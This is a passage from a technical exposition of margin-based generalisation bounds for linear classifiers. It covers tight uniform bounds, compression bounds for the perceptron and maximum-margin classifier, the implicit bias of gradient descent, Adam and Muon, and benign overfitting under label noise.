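When L is above zero, Grønlund and colleagues use a smaller set of about D/L inputs, so the sample contains each of them many times. Some still appear less often than expected, and w is wrong on those. The error of w on the training data is therefore lower than its true error by an amount of order √(L ln(1/L) · D/n).

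A separate theorem in the same paper applies to any learning algorithm. The inputs are about D orthogonal vectors. One is very common, and many of the others are so rare that the sample is unlikely to contain them. The algorithm can only guess the labels of the vectors it has not seen, even though some w of norm 1 labels them all correctly with margin γ. For every algorithm, there is some labelling on which the test error is at least a constant times D/n with probability at least 1%. This lower bound has no logarithmic factor, so a good algorithm might still do better than the uniform guarantee.

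### The tight bound of 2025

For L above zero, the upper bound still had ln n where the lower bound had ln(e/L). When L was large, the upper bound was even worse than the older Rademacher bound. Larsen and Schalburg closed the gap in February 2025. Their theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for any distribution with inputs of norm at most R, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w of norm 1 and every γ between R/√n and R satisfy

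test error ≤ L + c · ( √( L · (D ln(e/L) + ln(e/δ))/n ) + D ln(en/D)/n + ln(e/δ)/n ).

L is again the margin loss at γ, and the square root is zero when L = 0.

The margin loss L is the share of exceptions in the sample. The square root allows for a sample that underrepresents them, and it shrinks as exceptions become rarer. The term D ln(en/D)/n covers classifiers that are wrong only on inputs missing from the sample, so it remains even when L = 0. The last term, ln(e/δ)/n, grows slowly with the required confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% adds only 0.0002 to it at n = 60,000, before multiplying by c.

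Both logarithms come from counting the ways to choose the inputs on which w is wrong. There are about (eN/D)^D ways to choose D inputs from N, and the logarithm of this number is D ln(eN/D). This equals D ln(e/L) for N = D/L and D ln(en/D) for N = n. The 2025 bound for voting classifiers has the same structure, with ln(d)/γ² in place of R²/γ².

The proof improves on the one by Grønlund and colleagues, who replace w with a random substitute h. They project w into k dimensions and round the result to a grid, so there are only about e^(ck) possible substitutes to cover. They then bound the test error of w in terms of the test error of h, the test error of h in terms of its training error, and that training error in terms of the margin loss of w, using a threshold of γ/2 for h. The first and last steps each add to the bound the probability that the substitution shifts an inner product by more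 than γ/2, which is about e^(−γ²k/c) for R = 1. To make this probability smaller than 1/n, they needed k of order D ln n, which is the source of the ln n in their bound.

A tight bound needs k of order D ln(e/L), but then the loss is only a power of L, which doesn't shrink as n grows. Larsen and Schalburg noticed that most of this loss cancels, because the substitution moves nearly the same share of examples across the threshold in the training sample as in the distribution. The earlier proof added up the harmful crossings in both and ignored the ones that offset them.

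The remaining term is the difference between the sample average and the true average of the crossing probability. A Gaussian projection is rotationally invariant, so for inputs of length 1 this probability depends only on the margin y⟨w, x⟩. (Adding one coordinate gives all inputs the same length.) After some smoothing near the threshold, the probability can therefore replace the ramp loss in a Rademacher argument. Its slope is at most about e^(−γ²k/c)/γ, so contraction bounds the difference between the averages by about e^(−γ²k/c)/(γ√n). The extra factor of 1/(γ√n) allows the smaller k.

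Larsen and Schalburg also removed a smaller source of looseness in the bound. With probability about e^(−k/c), the substitute vector is too long to be on the finite grid, and the earlier proof added this probability to the bound. They instead use a sequence of grids, for vectors of norm up to 2, 4, 8 and so on, and handle all the grids together.

The improvement is modest. For n = 60,000 and L = 5%, replacing ln n with ln(e/L) reduces the square-root term by about 40%. But no guarantee that covers every w and depends only on L, R/γ, n and δ can improve on the resulting bound by more than a constant factor.

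### What the perceptron and the support vector machine achieve

A guarantee for one algorithm doesn't have to cover the w that is wrong on 48 unseen inputs if the algorithm never returns that w. The perceptron gives the simplest example. As shown earlier, it makes at most R²/γ² mistakes on data that some unit vector separates with margin γ. The proof allows repeated examples, so we can keep running the perceptron through the sample until it completes a pass without a mistake.

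Suppose we draw n + 1 examples and run the algorithm on all of them. At most D examples cause an update. If we leave out an example that never caused one, the algorithm makes the same updates and ends with the same w, which labels the missing example correctly. So if we leave out each example in turn, retrain on the other n and test on the missing one, at most D of the n + 1 tests fail.

All n + 1 examples come from the same distribution, so each of these tests has the same chance of failure as training on n examples and testing on a new one. The expected test error is therefore at most

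R² / (γ²(n + 1)).

There is no logarithm and no unknown constant. For D = 100 and n = 60,000, the limit is 0.17%.

Mohri's *Support Vector Machines* applies the same argument to support vector machines and notes that it bounds only the expected error, not the probability of a large one. An expected error of 0.17% still allows a 5% chance of an error as high as 3.3%. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the bound on expected error for the maximum-margin classifier in 1974, but no one proved a high-probability version without extra logarithmic factors until 2020.

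Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, proved that if the sample is separable and D is below n/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum-margin classifier has test error at most

2/(n − 2D) · ( D ln 4 + 2 ln(D + 2) + ln(1/δ) ).

R and γ are the values observed in the sample, so nobody has to choose γ in advance. For D = 100, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.50%.

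The proof starts from another result of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, that at most D of the examples would change the maximum-margin classifier if removed individually. So while more than D examples remain, we can delete one without changing the classifier. Deleting examples never raises R or lowers the margin, so the limit of D still applies after each deletion. We can repeat this until at most D examples are left. These determine the classifier, and adding back any of the others doesn't change it.

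Suppose this leaves 100 examples out of 60,000. Divide the sample into 200 blocks of 300. The 100 decisive examples lie in at most 100 blocks, so some choice of 100 blocks contains them all. Training on only the 30,000 examples in those blocks gives the same classifier. The other 30,000 examples act as a fresh test set, and the classifier makes no mistakes on them.

We don't know in advance which 100 of the 200 blocks contain the decisive examples, so the proof has to cover every choice. There are fewer than 4¹⁰⁰ choices, which adds 100 ln 4, or about 139, to ln(1/δ). Older arguments covered every choice of 100 examples out of 60,000, which adds at most about 740, and this amount grows with n. The block argument comes from *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020), which used it to prove a bound of order d/n for the same classifier.

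Hanneke and Kontorovich proved a similar bound for the perceptron's final w. In their bound, the number of mistakes the perceptron actually made, M, can replace D. If it makes 30 mistakes on 60,000 examples, its test error is at most 0.17% with 95% confidence. Earlier results at this rate needed a modified procedure that stored every intermediate w and chose among them with held-out data.

This is consistent with the lower bound that includes the logarithm, which shows only that some bad w exists. On the 12,000 inputs above, the maximum-margin classifier puts nearly all its weight on the shared coordinate. It has a margin of about 0.71 and labels every input correctly, including those not in the training sample. The lower bound for arbitrary algorithms does apply to the maximum-margin classifier, and Hanneke and Kontorovich's upper bound matches it up to constants.

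The result doesn't apply to every separating w with the same margin. If w reaches margin 0.1 on data where 0.7 is possible, only the uniform guarantee applies, unless we know something else about how the algorithm found w.

### The rates compared

The next table compares the bounds for R = 1, γ = 0.1, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05 when every training margin exceeds 0.1. Where a bound's constant is unknown, the table gives the value without it.

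| Guarantee | Covers | Value | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, 1999 | every w | 0.202 | unknown |
| Basic Rademacher bound | every w, γ fixed in advance | 0.087 | known |
| Gaussian noise | every w, γ fixed in advance | 0.043 | known |
| Grønlund and colleagues | every w | 0.018 | unknown |
| Larsen and Schalburg | every w | 0.012 | unknown |
| Hanneke and Kontorovich | maximum-margin classifier | 0.005 | known |
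| Leave-one-out | perceptron, on average | 0.002 | known |

The rows with unknown constants show only how the bounds scale. With the constants from Grønlund and colleagues' proof, the main term is about 220 instead of 0.018, so their theorem is vacuous here. The noise argument gives the best numerical guarantee in the table that covers every w, although its rate is not optimal. When D = 100, the basic bound falls to 1% at about 4.5 million examples, and the bound for the maximum-margin classifier does so at about 30,000.

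### When inputs vary mostly in a few directions

All these rates are the best possible only for the worst distribution with a given R/γ. When inputs vary mostly in a few directions, the margin-adapted dimension k_γ of Sabato and colleagues, introduced earlier, can replace D. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the mean squares of the input along its principal directions (the eigenvalues of the average of xxᵀ), it is the smallest k for which

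λ₍k+1₎ + … + λ_d ≤ γ²k.

Each of the k largest directions counts as one dimension, however large its variance, and the others count according to their squared length relative to γ². Adding a coordinate with enormous variance can make R²/γ² too large to be useful, but it raises k_γ by at most 1.

Suppose the input has 10,000 coordinates with variances λᵢ = 1/i², which fall off gradually. The mean squared norm is about 1.64. At γ = 0.1, the norm-based figure, which is the mean squared norm divided by γ², is 164. But k_γ is only 10, because the variances after the tenth add up to 0.095, just under γ²k = 0.1. At γ = 0.01, the norm-based figure rises to about 16,400 and k_γ to 100. So on these inputs, a margin ten times smaller needs about ten times as many examples, rather than a hundred times as many.

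Sabato and colleagues proved that, for any distribution, k_γ/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a learner who minimises the margin loss to come within ε of its best possible value. Their proof splits each linear function into a part on the k directions with the largest eigenvalues, where the dimension limits its complexity, and a part on the remaining directions, where the norm limits it. The learner doesn't need to know these directions, but calculating k_γ requires the eigenvalues, which an analyst can estimate from unlabelled inputs.

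The upper bound shrinks at the slow rate, whereas Sabato and colleagues' lower bound, of order k_γ, doesn't depend on the target error ε. The two therefore agree only when ε is moderate, such as 10%. They also showed that without the lower bound's assumptions about the inputs, the eigenvalues alone cannot give a useful lower bound.

Where the lower bound applies, it can show that a weak guarantee reflects a real difficulty. In the previous section's sparse problem, the Euclidean bound was vacuous with 10,000 examples. All 10,000 eigenvalues are 1, so at γ = 1 the condition is 10,000 − k ≤ k and the margin-adapted dimension is 5,000. A learner who only minimises Euclidean margin errors therefore needs a sample that grows in proportion to d, whereas with the ℓ1 norm the required sample grows only with ln d.

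## Why training without regularisation can find a large margin

A margin bound is useful only for a w with a large normalised margin. A support vector machine maximises this margin explicitly. Most practitioners instead train linear models and neural networks by gradient descent on the logistic loss, often with no term for the norm or the margin. For a linear model on separable data, gradient descent without such a term still approaches the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the data.

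The logistic loss on an example with functional margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). For large m it is almost equal to the exponential loss e^(−m), which is easier to work with. Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a small distance in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest.

### A loss with no minimum

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) start from the fact that no finite w minimises this loss on separable data. If some vector u separates the data, moving any w in the direction of u raises every functional margin and lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if all the functional margins, and therefore the norm of w, grow without limit.

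The direction of w converges, even though training doesn't literally find a w with a small norm. The predictions and the normalised margins depend only on that direction.

### Why the smallest margins decide the direction

For the exponential loss, each step adds to w a weighted sum of the signed inputs yᵢxᵢ, with weights proportional to e^(−mᵢ). Suppose w has norm 100 and two examples have normalised margins of 0.1 and 0.2. Their weights are proportional to e^(−10) and e^(−20), so the closer example counts about 22,000 times as much. At norm 200 the ratio is about 485 million. As w grows, almost all of each update comes from the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors.

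If the direction of w converges, its limit must therefore be a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Any separating vector of this kind is the maximum-margin classifier. To see why, scale it so that the support vectors have functional margin 1, and write it as ŵ = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Let v be any other vector that gives every example a functional margin of at least 1. Then

⟨v, ŵ⟩ = Σ αᵢyᵢ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ ≥ Σ αᵢ = ⟨ŵ, ŵ⟩,

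so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality v is at least as long as ŵ. No other vector achieves these margins with a smaller norm.

The norm grows logarithmically because the steps shrink as the loss does. If w = gŵ, the gradient is of order e^(−g), and a quantity that grows at rate e^(−g) is about ln t after time t. Soudry and colleagues' theorem makes this precise. From any starting point, with a small enough constant step size,

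w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than ln ln t for the rest. The starting point and the step size affect only ρ(t), so they don't change the final direction.

Convergence to the maximum margin depends on the exponential tail of the loss. If the loss fell like 1/m instead, examples with normalised margins of 0.1 and 0.2 would have weights in the ratio 4 to 1 however large w became, so the more distant example would keep influencing the direction of w. Soudry and colleagues report that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin.

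In parallel work, *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) also covers data that no linear classifier separates. It bounds the loss by comparing w with the sum of a fixed vector and a second vector that grows like ln t.

### Two examples followed through training

In this example, the input (1, 1) has label +1 and the input (−1, 3) has label −1. Multiplying each input by its label gives the signed inputs (1, 1) and (1, −3). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives both examples a margin of 1. The table shows w during gradient descent on the average exponential loss, starting from zero and taking very small steps, where t is the sum of the step sizes.

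| t | w | Functional margins | Smallest normalised margin | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.64, −0.24) | 0.40 and 1.37 | 0.583 | 0.46 |
| 10 | (2.28, −0.27) | 2.01 and 3.11 | 0.873 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | (6.78, −0.27) | 6.50 and 7.60 | 0.959 | 0.0010 |
| 10⁶ | (13.68, −0.27) | 13.41 and 14.51 | 0.980 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹² | (27.50, −0.27) | 27.23 and 28.32 | 0.990 | 10⁻¹² |

At the start both examples have the same weight, and w moves in the direction (1, −1). This lowers the loss on the longer input and leaves the loss on the other unchanged, so the longer input's weight falls relative to the other's. Once the example at (1, 1) has three times the weight of the longer one, their contributions to the second coordinate of the update cancel, and from then on w moves only in the direction (1, 0).

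The second coordinate stays at −(ln 3)/4, or about −0.27, and the functional margins always differ by about ln 3, but this difference shrinks relative to the norm of w as w grows. The smallest normalised margin falls short of its maximum, 1, by about 0.27/ln t. Although both predictions are correct from the start, the margin doesn't come within 1% of the maximum until t = 10¹².

### How fast the margin grows

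A short argument gives the rate for any dataset. It follows the proof in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* by Ji and Telgarsky (2019), simplified here to very small steps and inputs of length at most 1. Let

M(w) = −ln( e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−mₙ) ).

M is never larger than the smallest functional margin, and at w = 0 it equals −ln n. Its gradient is an average v of the signed inputs, with weights that add up to 1. Gradient descent moves w in the direction of v, so M rises by ‖v‖ for each unit of distance that w travels. If γ is the largest possible margin and u the unit vector that attains it, then ‖v‖ ≥ ⟨v, u⟩ ≥ γ. Since w has travelled at least ‖w‖ in total, the smallest functional margin is at least γ‖w‖ − ln n. Dividing by the norm gives

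smallest normalised margin ≥ γ − ln(n)/‖w‖.

*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) derives how fast ‖w‖ grows. The average loss L falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, which is at least γ²L², so L is at most 1/(1 + γ²t). L is also at least e^(−‖w‖), because no functional margin exceeds ‖w‖. Therefore ‖w‖ is at least ln(1 + γ²t), and the shortfall in the margin is of order 1/ln t.

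Normalised gradient descent divides each gradient by the current loss. With very small steps, w follows the same path as in plain gradient descent but doesn't slow down as the loss falls. Its norm ‖w‖ is at least γt, so the shortfall is at most ln(n)/(γt). For discrete steps, Ji and Telgarsky proved that the shortfall is at most (ln n + 1)/(γt).

Normalised gradient descent can reach a large margin much sooner than plain gradient descent. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.1, it needs about 2,040 steps to guarantee a margin of 0.05. For plain gradient descent, the same argument guarantees that margin only at about t = 10⁸². In the two-example problem, the normalised version comes within 1% of the maximum margin at t = 27.5, while plain gradient descent takes until t = 10¹².

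Ji and Telgarsky also showed that the factor ln n can occur in practice on a simple dataset, with one signed input at (0.1, 0) and n − 1 copies of (0.2, 0.2). The maximum-margin direction depends only on the single input, but the copies pull w towards the diagonal early in training. This gives w a component perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction of at least ln n − ln 2, which is about 8.5 for 10,000 examples. The component along the maximum-margin direction must grow much larger than this before w points close to that direction. Ji and Telgarsky note that the normalised steps are rarely used in practice, because the effective step size grows exponentially.

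*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) cites accelerated methods that are faster still, with a shortfall of order ln(t)/t². Large constant steps also help reduce the loss. According to *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026), a step size of 1/ε reduces the loss to ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε), where the power depends on the margin and the rank of the data.

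In simulations, w points roughly in the maximum-margin direction much sooner than the 1/ln t rate suggests. Bao proved a result of this kind, but it guarantees only weak alignment. The guaranteed cosine of the angle between the two directions is typically about √γ, or 0.1 when γ = 0.01.

If the maximum-margin direction misclassifies a test example, the slow growth of w makes that example's functional margin ever more negative, and its logistic loss grows like ln t. The average test loss can therefore rise while the test error falls. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network trained on small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using the validation error rather than the loss to decide when to stop training.

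### From training to test error

Suppose the distribution is separable with margin γ\*, meaning that some unit vector has a margin of at least γ\* on every example the distribution can produce. If training ran for ever, it would produce the maximum-margin classifier, whose training margin is at least γ\*, and Hanneke and Kontorovich's bound would apply.

Nobody trains for ever, and the 1/ln t rate suggests that the limit is out of reach. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, showed that this doesn't matter. A good test error needs only a margin of order γ\* on most of the training examples, and gradient descent gets there much earlier. With R = 1 and probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier at every training time T satisfies

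test error ≤ C · ( 1/(γ\*²T) + 1/(γ\*²n) ),

where C stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. The number of dimensions does not appear. Until T reaches about n, more training lowers the bound. After that it stays level, however long training continues.

The proof first bounds the norm of w. Let ε be the current training loss, and let c be the maximum-margin direction scaled to length ln(1/ε)/γ\*. Every example has a functional margin of at least ln(1/ε) under c, so the loss of c is at most ε. Because the loss is convex, descent moves w closer to any vector with a lower loss. Training started from w = 0, at distance ‖c‖ from c, so w is still within that distance and its norm is at most 2‖c‖ = 2 ln(1/ε)/γ\*.

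The average loss is ε, so at most a fraction √ε of the examples have a loss of √ε or more. The rest have a functional margin above ½ ln(1/ε), and dividing by the limit on the norm gives them a normalised margin above γ\*/4. Since ε is at most 1/(γ\*²T), the share of exceptions shrinks as training goes on.

For γ\* = 0.1 and T = 10⁸, ε is at most 10⁻⁶, so at most 0.1% of the examples have a margin of 0.025 or less. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the basic Rademacher bound limits the test error to 0.1% + 8% + 0.1%, or about 8.2%, in any number of dimensions. Shamir gets the faster rate in the theorem by trading off the size of the margin against the number of examples that fall short of it, and by using McAllester's bound instead of the basic one.

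The guarantee uses the following assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from the distribution that also produces the test examples.
- No input is longer than R (here 1).
- Some unit vector has margin at least γ\* on every possible example, so the classes don't overlap and no label is wrong.
- The loss is the exponential or logistic loss, with no penalty term.
- Training starts at w = 0 and follows the ordinary Euclidean gradient. Shamir covers gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and the limit of very small steps.
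- The boundary passes through the origin, or the offset is the weight of an added constant coordinate. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the usual support vector machine leaves b out.

The generalisation guarantee depends mostly on the third assumption, that the data can be separated with a large margin. Gradient descent converges to the maximum margin if the sample is separable, and a sample can be separable even when its labels are random. In the earlier example of orthonormal inputs with random labels, gradient descent still finds the maximum margin, but that margin is too small for a useful bound. Gradient descent therefore finds a large margin if the data allow one, but the theorem doesn't explain why real data should.

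### The optimiser chooses the norm

The argument about M(w) works in any norm. Steepest descent in a given norm moves w in the unit-norm direction that lowers the loss fastest. If we measure w and the distance it travels in that norm, M again rises by at least γ per unit of distance, where γ is now the maximum margin in that norm. With small steps, the smallest normalised margin is therefore still at least γ − ln(n)/‖w‖. Soudry and colleagues report that Gunasekar and others proved the general result in 2018.

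A single signed input (2, 1) is enough to show the difference:

| Method | Change to the weights at each step | Norm whose margin it maximises | Final direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | In proportion to the gradient | Euclidean | (2, 1) |
| Coordinate descent | Only the weight with the largest gradient | ℓ1 | (1, 0) |
| Sign descent | All weights by the same amount | ℓ∞ | (1, 1) |

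AdaBoost is a form of coordinate descent on the exponential loss, which is why its ℓ1 margins kept growing after its training error reached zero. But with its usual large steps, it doesn't always reach the maximum ℓ1 margin.

Spectral descent, a method for training weight matrices, keeps the singular directions of the gradient but sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. It maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm. On the single signed input diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, gradient descent converges in direction to diag(2, 1) and spectral descent to the identity matrix.

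A large margin in the ℓ∞ or spectral norm does not in general give a dimension-free bound. An analyst can still measure the Euclidean margins of the trained w and apply the Euclidean bound, but no theorem like Shamir's then guarantees that those margins will be large.

### Adam changes its preferred norm during training

Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the sum of the square root of the second and a small stability constant ε, which defaults to 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch. When a weight's gradient g is much larger than ε in magnitude, the ratio is close to the sign of g. When g is much smaller, the ratio is close to g/ε, so Adam is approximately ordinary gradient descent with a large step size.

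Earlier theorems showed that Adam maximises the ℓ∞ margin when ε is zero and the step sizes decrease. They also showed that with any fixed positive ε, Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum margin, because the gradients eventually become small compared with ε. Yet Soudry and colleagues had run Adam for two million epochs on a small dataset without reaching the Euclidean solution.

Fan and Szepesvári's analysis shows how both can be true. They study Adam with the whole training set at every step, a small fixed ε and step sizes that shrink like t^(−a). The classifier first comes close to the maximum ℓ∞ margin. Adam's updates then turn into gradient steps, but the classifier keeps its near-maximal ℓ∞ margin for a long time. The table gives the two time scales as ε shrinks. The target in the last column is a Euclidean margin below the maximum but higher than that of any classifier with the maximum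 ℓ∞ margin.

| Step size | Updates become gradient-like | Classifier reaches the Euclidean target |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/√t | after about (ln(1/ε))² steps | after a power of 1/ε |
| Proportional to 1/t | after a power of 1/ε | after a time exponential in a power of 1/ε |

The delay comes from the size of w. By the time the updates change, w already has a norm proportional to ln(1/ε), so training must move it a comparable distance to change its direction noticeably. But gradient steps are tiny when the loss is near zero, and the distance they cover grows only with the logarithm of the sum of the step sizes, so that sum must reach a power of 1/ε.

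Their experiments used eight synthetic datasets with 64 examples in 128 dimensions. For ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained when the updates had become almost pure gradient steps. The later turn can raise or lower the test error, depending on the data. Fan and Szepesvári connect the turn to grokking, in which some models improve on test data long after they fit their training data.

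Other details of the algorithm, including the batch size, also affect the limit. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent*, let ε shrink during training in a simplified Adam without running averages. They found that the rate of shrinking determines which of a continuum of classifiers training converges to. Fan and Szepesvári cite a result that Adam with ε = 0, trained on one example at a time, can in an extreme case reach the Euclidean maximum margin.

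The step size matters even if ε is zero. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended the ℓ∞ result to linear classifiers trained with a constant step size, provided the direction of the gradient converges to a vector with no zero entries. They also proved that Adam maximises no single kind of margin if the step size grows faster than √t, and for linear networks with more than two layers this happens even at a constant step size.

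### When Muon loses its spectral bias

Muon is a newer optimiser for the weight matrices of neural networks, and several developers of large language models have adopted it. Its idealised form is spectral descent with momentum. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that this form maximises the spectral-norm margin of a linear classifier. Computing singular vectors at every step is slow, so the practical version approximates them. It divides the gradient matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a stability constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, then applies a fixed polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1.

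*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that these two shortcuts change the limit. With any fixed number of polynomial steps and any positive stability constant, Muon converges to the Frobenius maximum margin, the same classifier gradient descent finds. The reason is similar to Adam's. Once the gradient G is much smaller than the stability constant, the matrix that enters the polynomial is almost exactly G divided by that constant. Near zero, the polynomial multiplies its input by about 3.4445, so five applications multiply the matrix by about 485 and leave the ratios of its singular values unchanged.

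This update differs from a true gradient step by a term of order ‖G‖², and these differences have a finite sum over all of training. Muon's w therefore stays within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path whose norm grows like ln t, so their directions agree in the limit.

With the default settings, the change is complete only when the gradient norm is well below 10⁻⁷/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Few real training runs reach gradients that small, so the theorem describes the limit better than it describes the models people deploy. Setting the stability constant to zero doesn't restore the spectral margin either. On the input diag(2, 1), the ratio of the first diagonal entry of w to the second should be 1 for the spectral solution and 2 for the Frobenius one, but Muon's five polynomial steps give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4.

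Wu and colleagues could recover the spectral margin by using more polynomial steps as training goes on. For a cubic polynomial simpler than Muon's, it is enough for the number of polynomial steps to grow like ln t, where t is the training step. Their schedule uses 35 polynomial steps at training step 1,000 and 69 at step one million. It is not yet known whether any such schedule works for Muon's own polynomial with a fixed stability constant.

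### The same labels, the same examples, opposite winners

Whether the spectral or the Euclidean bias gives the lower test error depends on the data. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, studied a model in which a small change to the data reverses the order. Each input is a matrix

X = yS + λuvᵀ.

The matrix S is a signal shared by all examples. The term λuvᵀ is a "shortcut", a random rank-one matrix specific to one example and orthogonal to the signal. A classifier can use it to memorise that example's label, but it is useless for predicting the labels of new examples. Each training label is flipped with probability ρ, while the test labels are correct.

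Braun and colleagues compare two arrangements of the shortcuts. In the dispersed arrangement, u and v both point in random directions, while in the collapsed one, all examples share the same v up to sign. They illustrate this with images that each have one altered pixel, which may lie anywhere in the image or only in one fixed column.

The main experiment used n = 100 examples and shortcut vectors with D = 100,000 dimensions. The signal had rank one and size 1, λ was 125 and ρ was 0.45. Spectral descent and gradient descent both fitted every training label after a single step. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral descent made almost no test errors, while gradient descent was close to chance. With dispersed shortcuts, gradient descent did much better than spectral descent.

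A rough calculation from the leading terms of the model shows why. It assumes that exactly 45 of the 100 labels are flipped. Each row compares the signal's contribution to a new example's score with the typical size of the contribution from the example's shortcut. Only the ratio matters, since w can have any scale.

| Shortcuts | Method | Signal | Shortcut noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Gradient descent, limit | 0.0006 | 0.032 | 0.02 |
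| Collapsed | Spectral descent, limit | 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Dispersed | Gradient descent, limit | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 6.4 |
| Dispersed | Spectral descent, limit | 0.003 | 0.0125 | 0.25 |
| Dispersed | Spectral descent, one step | 1 | 0.0125 | 80 |

A ratio of 2.5 corresponds to a test error of about 0.6%, and a ratio of 0.25 to about 40%. When the shortcuts are collapsed, their sum has rank one however many there are. Spectral descent sets that sum's only singular value to 1, the same as the signal's, so 100 strong shortcuts get no more weight than one. Gradient descent keeps their full strength, and the signal is lost. When the shortcuts are dispersed, their sum has rank 100, and spectral descent gives each direction as much weight as the signal.

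That alone would do little harm, as the last row shows, but continued training does the damage. At first the correctly labelled examples are in the majority, so each update adds to the signal part of w. This raises their margins and lowers those of the mislabelled examples, whose weight in the gradient therefore grows. Once the two groups have equal weight, the signal parts of successive updates begin to cancel, while the part of w that memorises shortcuts keeps growing at the full rate. If the shortcuts were exactly orthogonal, the limiting direction would contain no signal. It retains a small amount because random shortcuts are slightly correlated.

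This could not have been predicted from the spectral margin alone, because several classifiers can share the maximum. Braun and colleagues had to follow the weights of the training examples over time to find which one spectral descent selects. In the dispersed case, that classifier's test error falls exponentially with n but doesn't improve as D grows. After one spectral step, w also fits all the training labels, including the flipped ones, but its test error keeps falling as D grows. Further training therefore increases the test error while the training error stays at zero.

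## Noisy labels, perfect fitting and early stopping

Shamir's guarantee for gradient descent assumes that every label is correct. Real labels often contain mistakes, and an overparameterised linear classifier can fit those too. A classifier that fits every training label, right or wrong, is called interpolating. In some settings its test error is still close to the best possible. Theorists call this benign overfitting, and the margin bound cannot explain it.

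### A floor under the bound

Suppose random errors flip each label, in the training and test data alike, with a probability η below ½. A classifier that disagrees with the correct label on a fraction e of inputs then disagrees with a fresh noisy label with probability

η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e = η + (1 − 2η)e.

Every classifier has a test error of at least η. An interpolating w has zero margin loss at any γ below its smallest margin, so the bound on its test error is just the complexity term 2R/(γ√n) plus the small confidence term. Whenever the bound holds, these two terms must add up to at least η, however large the sample. The same is true of any valid bound that adds a complexity term to the margin loss, including Larsen and Schalburg's tight one.

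A bound on the noisy error can still be informative, but it has to be very close to η. With η = 0.2, proving that w gets at most 1% of the correct labels wrong requires a bound of 0.206. A bound of 0.22 allows an error of 3.3% on the correct labels, and a bound of 0.4, twice η, allows 33%.

Applying the theorem to the correct labels is valid but doesn't help. Since w fits the flipped training labels, its training error against the correct labels is about η. The bound is therefore at least about η, even if w labels almost every new input correctly.

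The theorem also implies a limit on how wide a margin noisy data can have. With a million examples, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that some w separates the sample with a margin of more than about 2% of R.

### Why raising γ does not help

Choosing a larger γ and counting a few awkward examples as errors, as in an earlier section, would work here if w gave the correctly labelled examples wide margins and the flipped ones narrow margins. With γ between the two, the margin loss would be about η and the complexity term could be small, so the bound would be close to the best possible error. This approach fails if all the training margins are equal, because the margin loss jumps from 0 to 1 as γ passes their common value.

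Equal margins are common in high dimensions. Standard Gaussian inputs have squared length about d and inner products of order √d. For such inputs, the shortest w that gives every example a functional margin of exactly 1 is a combination of the signed inputs, with coefficients of roughly (1 − r)/d, where r is the interference from the other n − 1 examples. A typical r is of size √(n/d), and the largest of the n values is about √(2 ln(n) · n/d), so all the coefficients are likely to be positive if d is above 2n ln n. As the previous section showed, w is then the maximum-margin classifier, and every example is a support vector. For 1,000 examples, this takes about 13,800 dimensions.

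Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu proved a theorem with this scaling in 2021. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that requires d to be at least a constant times n ln(n) ln(1/δ). In this regime the maximum-margin classifier is also the smallest-norm least-squares fit to the labels +1 and −1, which has an explicit formula. According to *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022), Muthukumar and colleagues used this connection to study the maximum-margin classifier when some labels are flipped.

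### How memorised errors can be harmless

In the following simple model, w can fit wrong labels and still predict well. The first coordinate of each input is v times the correct label, and the other d coordinates are standard Gaussian noise. If d is much larger than n, the noise vectors of different training examples are nearly orthogonal. In the calculation below, we assume they are exactly orthogonal and have squared length d.

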